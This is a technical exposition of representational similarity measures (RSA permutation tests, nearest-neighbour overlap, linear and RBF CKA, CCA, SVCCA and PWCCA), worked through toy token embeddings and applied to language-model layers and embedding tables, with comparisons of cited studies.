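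Strong clusters among the embeddings would raise the score, because the differences between near and far pairs would be larger relative to the random part. Averaging the hidden states of each token type would also raise it if the updates vary with context.

### Testing a score against shuffled labels

The 499,500 distances between 1,000 tokens are not independent, as *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* explains, because each token affects 999 of them. If we treated them as independent, we would expect chance correlations of around 0.0014, and a score of 0.01 would look overwhelming.

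The error can be large. If distances depend mostly on how far each token lies from the centre of the cloud, an outlying token is far from everything, and comparing the two tables amounts to comparing two lists of 1,000 numbers. Chance correlations are then around $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, which is more than twenty times the naive figure.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the tokens. The test keeps the table for $X$ fixed, randomly reassigns the token labels of $Y$, reorders the rows and columns of $Y$'s table to match, and recomputes the score. The study of object-similarity judgments did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. The test is valid because a reordered table still holds the distances between the same points, which preserves the dependence among those distances. Shuffling the individual distances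 would destroy that dependence and bring back the original error.

The four-token example has only 24 orderings, so even a perfect copy cannot get a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, and their toolbox requires 20. But with the thousands of tokens in language model studies, even a very weak relation will be significant. Nili and colleagues make a similar point about brains, where many models explain some of the variance, so finding one that does is "a very low bar". The size of the score and how it compares with other baselines are more informative than significance.

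The test also can't show that layer 3 is closer to the embeddings than layer 9, because shuffling simulates the case where neither layer is related to them. To compare the layers, one can resample the tokens with replacement many times and check how often the same layer is closer. Nili and colleagues warn that the basic version of this method is slightly optimistic.

If the data has one row per occurrence and "bank" appears 100 times, shuffling the rows individually separates those 100 occurrences. A layer can then pass the permutation test just by placing occurrences of the same word near each other, even if it has lost every relation between different words. Using one row per type avoids this.

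### Comparing lists of nearest neighbours

Most pairs of tokens have little to do with each other, so most of the distances in an RSA score are between unrelated words. If the question is whether "Nissan" is still near "Mazda", a more direct measure is to list each token's $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$ and in $Y$ and count how many appear on both lists:

$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\,\big|$$

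Here $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ tokens nearest to token $i$ in $X$. The score is 1 if all the sets match and about $k/(n-1)$ if they are unrelated.

This local score and the global RSA score can disagree in both directions. Suppose 1,000 tokens form two distant clusters, 500 money words and 500 numbers, and a layer shuffles the tokens at random within each cluster. Pairs within a cluster are still close and pairs across clusters are still far apart, so the rank correlation is about 0.75, and the Pearson correlation approaches 1 as the clusters get further apart. But on average, only about 2 per cent of a token's ten nearest neighbours stay the same.

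Suppose that 1,100 tokens form 100 tight groups of 11, such as car makers or years, and that a layer moves each group as a block to a random new place. Each token keeps its ten nearest neighbours, so the local score is 1. But more than 99 per cent of token pairs are between groups, so the rank correlation is only about 0.03. One has to report both scores to tell these cases apart.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) applied the local measure to 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and took the hidden state of each text's last token after every layer. They then compared every layer of each model with every layer of the others, using cosine distance and ten neighbours.

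For a text about an ice-climbing course, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest texts. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. The lists at layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had no text in common. The neighbours at the earlier layers seemed to have little in common with the ice-climbing text until Wolfram and Schein noticed that many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. They found no such explanation for the neighbours at the later layers.

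For every pair of models, the average overlap was higher between layers at similar relative depths than between other layers. The scores were also far above the chance level of 10/2,047, or about 0.005. As with tokens, the comparisons between layers aren't independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein therefore resampled the table of layer-by-layer scores in five-by-five blocks, which keeps that resemblance but scrambles the larger pattern. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005.

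If a text has completely different neighbours in two layers of the same model, at most one of those layers can match the neighbours in the embedding table. This is evidence against a single arrangement lasting through the whole model, but it concerns texts more than tokens. The last token's hidden state may carry a lot of information about the whole passage, whereas the embedding table can't distinguish passages by their last token when they end with the same full stop, as many do.

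Their test with 2,048 strings of 100 random characters comes closer to testing token identity. Strings with the same last few characters, such as "Uc", tended to be neighbours in early and late layers, but not in middle layers. This suggests that the identity of the last few tokens can dominate the distances in early and late layers and stop dominating them in the middle, at least for text without meaning.

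### Shared geometry in embedding tables

Lee and colleagues compared the embedding tables of different models, using both global and local measures. For the global measure, they sampled 20,000 tokens from each of three model families (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each table, and took the Pearson correlation between tables over these roughly 200 million pairs. Correlations were high between most models in the same family, even though their vectors have different numbers of dimensions, and were close to 1 between Llama 3 models and their own instruction-tuned versions. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the untied Llama 3 input matrices already mentioned.

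For the local measure, they wrote each embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights across models. Rotating, rescaling or shifting the embeddings doesn't change these weights. Most tokens had very similar weights, and Lee and colleagues report the same trend for Gemma 2 and the Llama 3 input matrices. So some models seem to have similar immediate neighbourhoods but different overall arrangements, as in the example with the 100 groups.

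Their other local measure counts the principal components around each token. For Gemma 2, by contrast, these counts correlated poorly between models. One possible reason is that each count uses 1,200 neighbours, which is no longer very local, and the models may agree only on the closest few.

Lee and colleagues also say that the alignment between models seems to persist in the hidden layers, but their evidence is indirect. It comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more requests. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix that converts one model's output vectors into another's. They applied this matrix to the first model's steering vectors and added the results to the second model's hidden states. In most cases, the transferred vectors had much the same effect as the second model's own.

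This suggests that roughly the same matrix relates the two models' output vectors and their hidden states. It doesn't show that either model's hidden states keep the distances in its embedding table. The steering vectors might still transfer if both models had rearranged their tokens in the same way. That is a real possibility, since the models Wolfram and Schein studied changed their neighbour relations with depth in similar ways.

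## Centered kernel alignment (CKA)

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is RSA with dot products in place of distances, except that it keeps the diagonals of the two tables. The resulting formula takes much less computation, and rewriting it shows which parts of the embedding geometry count towards the score.

### From distances to dot products

The distance between two tokens depends on their dot product and their lengths:

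$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = x_i\cdot x_i + x_j\cdot x_j - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

For vectors of fixed length, a larger dot product therefore means a smaller distance. Let $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ be the $n \times n$ table of dot products between token embeddings, and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$ the same table for hidden states. The centred toy embeddings of "bank" (2, 1), "loan" (1, 2), "seven" (−1, −2) and "eight" (−2, −1) give this $K$:

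| | bank | loan | seven | eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| loan | 4 | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| seven | −4 | −5 | 5 | 4 |
| eight | −5 | −4 | 4 | 5 |

The diagonal holds each vector's squared length, so it carries information that the zeros in a distance table do not. Each row adds up to zero because the vectors are centred. The average entry is then also zero, and the Pearson correlation between the two complete tables simplifies to

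$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is also the cosine between the two tables if we write each one out as a long list, which is where the word "alignment" comes from.

Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that removes the large tables from the calculation:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\mathsf T}YY^{\mathsf T}\big) = \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2$$

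Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all its squared entries. The first step works because both tables are symmetric. For the second, moving the last matrix of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so we can write it as $\mathrm{tr}(Y^{\mathsf T}X\,X^{\mathsf T}Y)$. This is a matrix times its own transpose, and the trace of such a product is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Applying the same identity to the denominator gives the usual formula:

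$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is $n$ times the covariance between one dimension of the hidden states and one dimension of the embeddings. The matching-dimension test uses only the diagonal of this matrix, which pairs each dimension with the same-numbered one. CKA uses every pair, so it can still detect an embedding dimension that a layer has spread over many hidden-state dimensions. $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is also much smaller than $K$, with about 590,000 entries instead of 2.5 billion for GPT-2 small's full vocabulary.

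The numerator is a sum of squares, so linear CKA is never negative. It runs from 0, when no dimension of one space covaries with any dimension of the other, to 1, when the two tables are proportional. Suppose a layer swaps the vectors of "bank" and "loan" and leaves those of the two numbers unchanged. All four entries of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ are then 9, and their squares add up to 324. Both $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ have the entries 10, 8, 8 and 10, whose squares add up to 328. CKA is therefore 324/328, or about 0.99, although half the tokens have the wrong vector. The variance-weighted form below shows why the score is so high.

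### The independence test behind it, and other kernels

Gretton and colleagues proposed the numerator in 2005, in a more general form, as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. They called it the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), and its usual estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$$

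$I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Multiplying a table by $H$ on both sides subtracts its row and column means, which has the same effect on $K$ as centring the vectors first. With dot-product tables, HSIC is the sum of all squared covariances between the two spaces. Doubling every hidden state would quadruple HSIC, so CKA divides HSIC by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$. Kornblith and colleagues point out that statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient.

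A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two vectors, and the dot product is the simplest one. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x_i,x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. At a distance of $\sigma$ the similarity is 0.61, and at $3\sigma$ it is 0.01, so a narrow bandwidth concentrates the comparison on close neighbours. With a very wide bandwidth, the exponential is nearly linear in the squared distance. Centring the table then leaves a multiple of the dot products, and the score approaches linear CKA.

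Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately in each space. If a layer doubles all distances, $\sigma$ doubles too and the score stays the same, whereas with a fixed $\sigma$ the score could change.

The choice between a linear and an RBF kernel made little difference in most of their experiments, but it mattered in one test on transformers. They trained ten translation models from different random starts and checked how often each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in another model, counting attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers. With vectors taken after each addition to the residual stream, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 73.6 per cent of the time. With an RBF kernel, the rate was 76.2, 98.1 and 90.0 per cent for bandwidths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance.

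A narrow bandwidth makes CKA focus on close neighbours, such as "Nissan" and "Mazda", but it can also make the score uninformative. At 0.2 times the median, two tokens at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004. If all the distinct tokens are roughly that far apart in both spaces, both similarity tables are almost the identity matrix, and CKA is close to 1 whatever the layer has done. This could easily happen in high-dimensional spaces, where distances tend to be similar.

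### Why rotation doesn't change the score and stretching does

Suppose that we rotate the hidden states by $Q$ and multiply them by a number $c$. The new table of dot products is

$$(cYQ)(cYQ)^{\mathsf T} = c^2\,YQQ^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T} = c^2 L$$

because $QQ^{\mathsf T} = I$. The factor $c^2$ appears in the numerator and the denominator of CKA and cancels. The same argument holds for $X$, so the two spaces can have different rotations and different scales.

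If we replace $Q$ with a general invertible matrix $A$, the table becomes $YAA^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}$. This is usually not a multiple of $L$, because $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is a multiple of the identity only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. For example, if the embeddings have 768 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, and a layer multiplies one dimension by 100 and copies the rest exactly, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.04, even though every embedding is still recoverable.

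### The dispute over which invariances are right

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) would count that drop as an error. It describes each dimension by the list of its values on all $n$ inputs and defines the layer as the subspace that these lists span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Multiplying the layer by an invertible matrix mixes its dimensions, but the mixing can be reversed, so the subspace stays the same. On this definition, a similarity measure has to give the same score before and after the multiplication. This invariance also makes it possible to compare layers that have no natural alignment, such as layers from two different architectures.

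The argument that the next layer's weights can undo such a matrix is weaker for a transformer's residual stream than for a plain network, because layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before it reaches the weights. A stretch, unlike a rotation, changes the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors, and one fixed set of weights cannot correct for that.

Kornblith and colleagues argue, partly from how networks train, that a similarity measure should ignore rotation but not stretching. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the largest variance, so stretching the input changes what the network learns and when, while rotating it does not. They see the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales each dimension during training, as further evidence that scale matters. But Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, so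 the argument supports invariance to rotation less directly for models trained with Adam than for those trained with plain gradient descent.

They also found evidence in their translation models that scale carries information. Each part of the model normalises its input and then multiplies every dimension by a learned factor. After this multiplication, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, in which inputs to attention parts resembled one another more than they resembled inputs to feed-forward parts. The pattern was consistent across the ten models. A measure that ignores the scale of each dimension cannot detect this pattern, because it gives the same result before and after the multiplication.

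Raghu and colleagues also take variance into account. They describe a space A with 50 dimensions and two larger spaces, B and C, with 200 dimensions each. Both contain a perfect copy of A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful in C, but a fully invariant measure gives B and C the same score against A. Raghu and colleagues therefore discard the directions with the lowest variance before comparing, assuming that these are mostly noise, and treat the remaining directions equally. CKA instead weights every direction by its variance, so the disagreement is partly about how variance should count. Kornblith and colleagues admit that the underlying problem is "ill-defined", because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a similarity measure should capture.

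### CKA as overlaps weighted by variance

Writing both spaces in terms of their principal components shows how CKA uses variance. Let $u_X^i$ be the list of the $n$ tokens' positions along the $i$-th principal component of the embeddings, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be $n$ times the variance along that component. Define $u_Y^j$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ in the same way for the hidden states. Kornblith and colleagues show that

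$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The dot product $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle$ is the correlation, across tokens, between component $i$ of the embeddings and component $j$ of the hidden states. CKA squares each of these correlations, multiplies it by the variances of the two components and adds up the results.

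Suppose each space has one direction with variance 9 and one with variance 1. If the two spaces share only the high-variance direction, and the low-variance directions are unrelated to anything in the other space, the numerator is 9 × 9 = 81. The denominator is 81 + 1 = 82, so CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If the spaces share only the low-variance direction, the numerator is 1 × 1 = 1, and CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. The scores differ this much even though the layer preserves one of the two directions perfectly in both cases.

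The toy embeddings have exactly this ratio, since their variances are 4.5 along the direction that separates money words from numbers and 0.5 along the other. Exchanging "bank" and "loan" keeps the money–number direction intact but makes the values along the low-variance direction uncorrelated with the original ones, which is why the score was 324/328, or 81/82. In the opposite case, a layer has the hidden states (2, 1) for "bank", (−2, −1) for "loan", (−1, −2) for "seven" and (1, 2) for "eight". This layer groups "bank" with "eight" and "loan" with "seven", keeps only the original low-variance direction, and scores 1/82. Centring is essential here, because if we add the original offset (6, 3) back to both sets of vectors and skip the centring, the same layer's score rises from 0.01 to 0.84.

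High CKA also requires each direction to keep its share of the variance. Suppose a layer preserves two directions perfectly but swaps their variances, so that one falls from 9 to 1 and the other rises from 1 to 9. CKA is then (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/82, or about 0.22. For token embeddings, CKA therefore measures whether the dominant directions of the embedding table remain dominant in the hidden states. If the largest direction mainly separated common tokens from rare ones, a layer could score well by keeping that contrast, even if it scrambled word meanings.

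CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so a few dominant directions can outweigh the rest even when they hold a minority of the variance. For example, if an embedding table of width 768 has variance 20 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other 758, the ten directions hold 21 per cent of the variance. A layer that preserves those ten and replaces everything else with unrelated values of the same variance still scores 0.84.

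The spread of variance also determines how CKA responds to dilution. In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, the embedding's share of the squared length after layer 6 was 1/13. With many more tokens than dimensions, and updates that are uncorrelated with the embeddings and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, CKA is 1/13, or about 0.08, if the embeddings also spread evenly. If the embeddings' variance lies in ten directions, CKA is about 0.56. Two models with the same amount of dilution can therefore have very different scores, so it helps to report the variances of the principal components alongside CKA.

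Kornblith and colleagues also suggest a way to see which components produce a score. They multiply the list $u_X^i$ by the table $L$. If the result points in the same direction as $u_X^i$, the tokens' arrangement along that component is also a component of the hidden states, and the length of the result gives its weight there. In pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts, they found that the shared part consisted mainly of the largest components. In the layer just before the output, it had about ten dimensions, matching the ten image classes. For token embeddings, the method could distinguish a layer that keeps only a few broad contrasts from one that also keeps the finer ones.

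### What counts as a row in language-model studies

Some researchers use one row per text in each matrix, taken from the text's last token. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this with 800 reasoning problems and averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of 14 language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

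Other studies use one row per token position. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained tiny transformers on artificial grammars and stacked the attention and feed-forward outputs from every position of every test sequence, taken before they are added to the residual stream. Across the 435 pairs of 30 two-layer models with different random initializations, the average CKA score was about 0.25 for attention outputs and 0.54 for feed-forward outputs. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, also stacked all token positions, but they took vectors from 11 places in each layer, including the attention queries and keys, and compared all these places within one model. These vectors have different widths, which CKA allows because both dot-product tables are $n \times n$.

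Another option is pooling, or averaging the hidden states of all tokens in a text to get one row. Pooling the same hidden states can reverse a result. Suppose the hidden states at each of two layers vary along two directions, one with variance 9 that depends on the current token and one with variance 1 that depends on the topic of the text. The layers share the token direction, but their topic directions are unrelated. With one row per position, CKA is 81/82. If we average over 100 tokens per text, and the token values vary independently, the variance of the token direction falls to 0.09 while that of the topic direction stays at 1. CKA is then 0.0081/1.0081, or about 0.01.

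So a score of 0.875 for last tokens can't be compared with one of 0.25 for all positions. The studies also use different vectors and different numbers of rows, and small samples inflate CKA. Even within the translation models of Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA found the corresponding layer between 73.6 and 95.6 per cent of the time, depending on where in the layer they took the vectors.

Last-token rows are particularly unsuitable for comparisons with the embedding table. If every prompt ends with the same token, all rows of $X$ are identical, centring turns them into zeros, and the CKA formula becomes 0/0. This may be why Usama and Chang report a score of 0.000 for the embedding layer, although a value near zero could also have other causes. Pooling gives $X$ a different row for each text, but that row is an average of the text's word vectors, so the comparison is between texts rather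 than tokens.

Using every position compares tokens but gives frequent ones disproportionate weight. If "bank" appears 100 times and "loan" once, pairs of "bank" with itself fill 10,000 cells of each table, and "loan" with itself fills one. With one row per token type, each word paired with itself fills one cell.

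## Canonical correlation and SVCCA

CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which the tokens vary most. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, treats directions equally, however much the tokens vary along them. It looks for a direction in the embeddings and a direction in the hidden states along which the tokens' positions are most strongly correlated. CCA therefore tests whether the structure can be recovered linearly, even if the distances between tokens have changed.

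### Pairs of matching directions

A direction in the embedding space is a list of $d$ weights, $w_X$. Multiplying a token's entries by these weights and adding up the products gives the token's position along that direction, so $Xw_X$ lists the positions of all $n$ tokens. A second set of weights, $w_Y$, does the same for the hidden states. CCA chooses the two directions for which the lists $Xw_X$ and $Yw_Y$ correlate most highly, and this correlation is the first canonical correlation. It then looks for the next best pair, whose positions must be uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the directions run out:

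$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\,w_Y^i}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(Xw_X^i,\,Yw_Y^i\big) \quad\text{with}\quad Xw_X^i \perp Xw_X^j,\ \ Yw_Y^i \perp Yw_Y^j \ \text{ for } j<i$$

In practice, a single matrix calculation gives all the pairs at once. Let $Q_X$ be an orthonormal basis for the columns of $X$. Its columns have length 1 and are uncorrelated, and their weighted sums produce exactly the same lists as weighted sums of the columns of $X$. One such matrix is $X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1/2}$. With $Q_Y$ defined in the same way, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X$, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its main axes. Kornblith and colleagues use two summary scores, the mean squared correlation and the mean correlation:

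$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p}, \qquad \bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_*}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of dimensions in the smaller of the two spaces, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. The first score is the numerator of CKA divided by $p$, computed on versions of $X$ and $Y$ in which every direction has the same variance.

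In the toy example, the layer that exchanges "bank" and "loan" keeps only the high-variance direction, and the layer that groups "bank" with "eight" keeps only the low-variance one. Each layer has canonical correlations of 1 and 0, so both summary scores are 0.5 for each layer, whereas their CKA scores were 0.99 and 0.01, respectively.

CCA can undo stretching, but it can't remove what the layers add in the same directions as the embeddings. In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, if the embeddings and the updates spread evenly over all dimensions, every canonical correlation after layer 6 is about 0.28, and the mean squared correlation is 0.08, the same as CKA. If the embeddings vary in only ten directions, the mean correlation over those ten is 0.93, whereas CKA was 0.56.

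### SVCCA and its threshold

Small changes to the data can alter low-variance directions a lot, so Raghu and colleagues discard these directions before comparing the matrices. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps just enough principal components of each matrix to reach a set share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, then runs CCA on these components and averages the correlations.

Some evidence suggests that the discarded directions are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found that 25 SVCCA directions from a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with their final state, in image classifiers and recurrent language models. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after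 the networks' performance had levelled off, although the directions that stabilised early stayed stable.

This evidence is about what a network needs for its task, which isn't the same as the structure of an embedding table. The difference between "Nissan" and "Mazda" may account for very little variance and still be part of that structure.

The threshold also means that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the same subspace above the threshold. Suppose a layer copies the toy embeddings exactly but multiplies the low-variance direction by ten. Plain CCA gives a score of 1. The variances in the hidden states are 4.5 and 50, so SVCCA with a 90 per cent threshold keeps the money–number direction of the embeddings and the other direction of the hidden states. These two are uncorrelated, so the score is 0. In Raghu and colleagues' image networks, similarity dropped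 slightly across batch normalisation because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99 per cent of the variance. An outlier dimension can make this effect extreme, because SVCCA may then keep that direction and little else.

When the variance is spread across many directions, however, the threshold removes very few of them. In the earlier example of a 768-dimensional table with variance 20 in ten directions and 1 in each of the rest, the 99 per cent rule removes only nine directions.

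Raghu and colleagues describe the rule as keeping enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. In the toy table, the larger direction has 90 per cent of the variance but only 75 per cent of the summed standard deviations. A 90 per cent threshold therefore keeps one direction if it is applied to variance and both if it is applied to standard deviations.

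### Weighting the correlations instead

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original data. Let $h_i$ be the tokens' positions along the $i$-th canonical direction of $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $x_j$ be column $j$ of $X$. Then

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \big|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\big|$$

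Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on pairs of artificial matrices with 200 dimensions and 2,000 data points. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions held a signal that both matrices shared, up to a rotation, and the rest held weak, unrelated noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the unweighted mean also fell, while PWCCA stayed almost level. SVCCA scored between the two.

In the toy table, the weights are 6 for the high-variance direction and 2 for the other. The two damaged layers therefore get PWCCA scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

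| Measure | Layer keeps only the high-variance direction | Layer keeps only the low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, either summary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 90 per cent of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear regression, $R^2$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The regression score, $R^2$, is the share of the embeddings' variance that a linear function of the hidden states can predict. Kornblith and colleagues show that its formula differs from PWCCA's only in squaring the dot products in $\alpha_i$ and the correlations $\rho_i$. Like regression, PWCCA gives a different score if $X$ and $Y$ are swapped, because its weights come from only one of them.

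Kornblith and colleagues also describe canonical ridge, a version of CCA that connects several of the measures in the table. It adds one constant to the variances of the embeddings and another to those of the hidden states before equalising them, so that low-variance directions count for less. When both constants are zero, this is ordinary CCA. The suitably normalised score approaches the regression $R^2$ as the embeddings' constant grows without limit and the hidden states' constant stays at zero, and it approaches linear CKA as both grow without limit. They don't recommend canonical ridge for exploratory work because it requires choosing the constants.

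PWCCA is also not invariant to rotation, because it uses absolute values instead of squares. A direction spread evenly over all 768 dimensions gets about 28 times the weight of an equally strong direction along a single axis, because the absolute values of its entries add up to $\sqrt{768}$ instead of 1. This partly brings back the dependence on coordinates that CCA was supposed to remove.

Some researchers compute different weights under the same name. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sums the absolute values of the entries of each $h_i$, without multiplying by the columns of $X$, and attributes this to the reference code of Morcos and colleagues. If every $h_i$ has length 1, these sums will usually be similar, so the score will be close to the unweighted mean. In the toy table, the sums are equal, so both layers score 0.5 again.

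### When there are too few tokens

Invertible linear maps don't change CCA scores, so CCA has a weakness when there are too few tokens. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if $X$ and $Y$ both have rank $n$, meaning that no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then any measure with this invariance gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third matrix.

If there are as many dimensions as tokens, $X$ is a square matrix with an inverse, and $A = X^{-1}Y$ is an invertible map for which $XA = Y$. The measure can't distinguish $X$ from $XA$, so it can't distinguish $X$ from $Y$. If there are more dimensions than tokens, we can add rows to $X$ and $Y$ until both are square and invertible, and compute $A$ from the enlarged matrices. The original rows still satisfy $XA = Y$.

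If the third matrix is $X$ itself, the common score is the score $X$ gets when compared with itself, which for CCA is 1. Every other full-rank matrix therefore also scores as a perfect copy of $X$. *DOCS* (2025), a study of weight matrices in language models, proves the special case that CCA gives all pairs of square orthogonal matrices the same score.

Centring removes one dimension, so CCA starts to fail at $n - 1$ dimensions for centred matrices. DeepSeek-V4 has 7,168 dimensions, so with 5,000 token types, any full-rank layer would get a CCA score of exactly 1, even if its hidden states were assigned to tokens at random.

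A somewhat longer list of tokens doesn't solve the problem. Two $d$-dimensional subspaces of an $(n-1)$-dimensional space share at least $2d - (n-1)$ dimensions, just as two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line. With 10,000 tokens, the embeddings and hidden states of DeepSeek-V4 would have at least 4,337 canonical correlations equal to 1, so the mean couldn't fall below 0.6. The forced overlap disappears at 14,337 tokens, but even then unrelated data score far above zero. The toy table has four tokens and two dimensions, so one of its two canonical correlations is always 1, and its score of 0.5 is the lowest that any two-dimensional layer could have received.

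SVCCA avoids this only if it keeps few components. For example, if there are 500 tokens and the 99 per cent rule keeps 450 components on each side, at least 401 of the 450 correlations are 1, and the mean is at least 0.89.

A longer text also doesn't help if it adds occurrences but no new types. Suppose a text has 10,000 occurrences of 500 types, and the embeddings of these types are linearly independent in 768 dimensions. A linear map can then turn them into any other 500 vectors, including one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position for the token's type and zeros elsewhere. CCA therefore gives the same score to a table with "Nissan" next to "Mazda", a table with random rows, and a list of one-hot labels. The score measures only how well linear functions of the hidden states separate the types, which can be worth measuring. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), a study of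 models that process recorded speech, uses PWCCA with one-hot vectors for 500 words to measure how much information about word identity a layer contains.

### Which measure finds the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues intended their layer-matching test, described earlier for the translation models, as a general check for similarity measures. They also ran it on ten small image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The two Transformer columns show results for the translation models' encoders, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences, at two of the four places where Kornblith and colleagues took vectors.

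| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers, output of attention or feed-forward part | Transformers, after addition to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
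| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

For the image classifiers, random guessing would be right about one time in nine or ten, so the CCA family does roughly as well as chance or worse. Kornblith and colleagues tried other SVCCA thresholds, and none revealed the order of the layers. People often cite this result as the reason to prefer CKA.

In the Transformers, by contrast, every measure beats the chance rate of about 8 per cent, and in the residual stream, plain CCA finds the right layer far more often than linear CKA. One possible reason is that these Transformers' layers all have the same width, whereas the image classifiers' layers vary, and CCA can find more accidental matches in a wider layer. The residual stream may also suit CCA because neighbouring layers share most of the running total, which makes their largest components similar. The differences between layers may then lie in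 smaller components, to which linear CKA gives little weight. SVCCA did worse than plain CCA with the same summary score at all four places, so the low-variance directions it discards apparently held useful information in these models.

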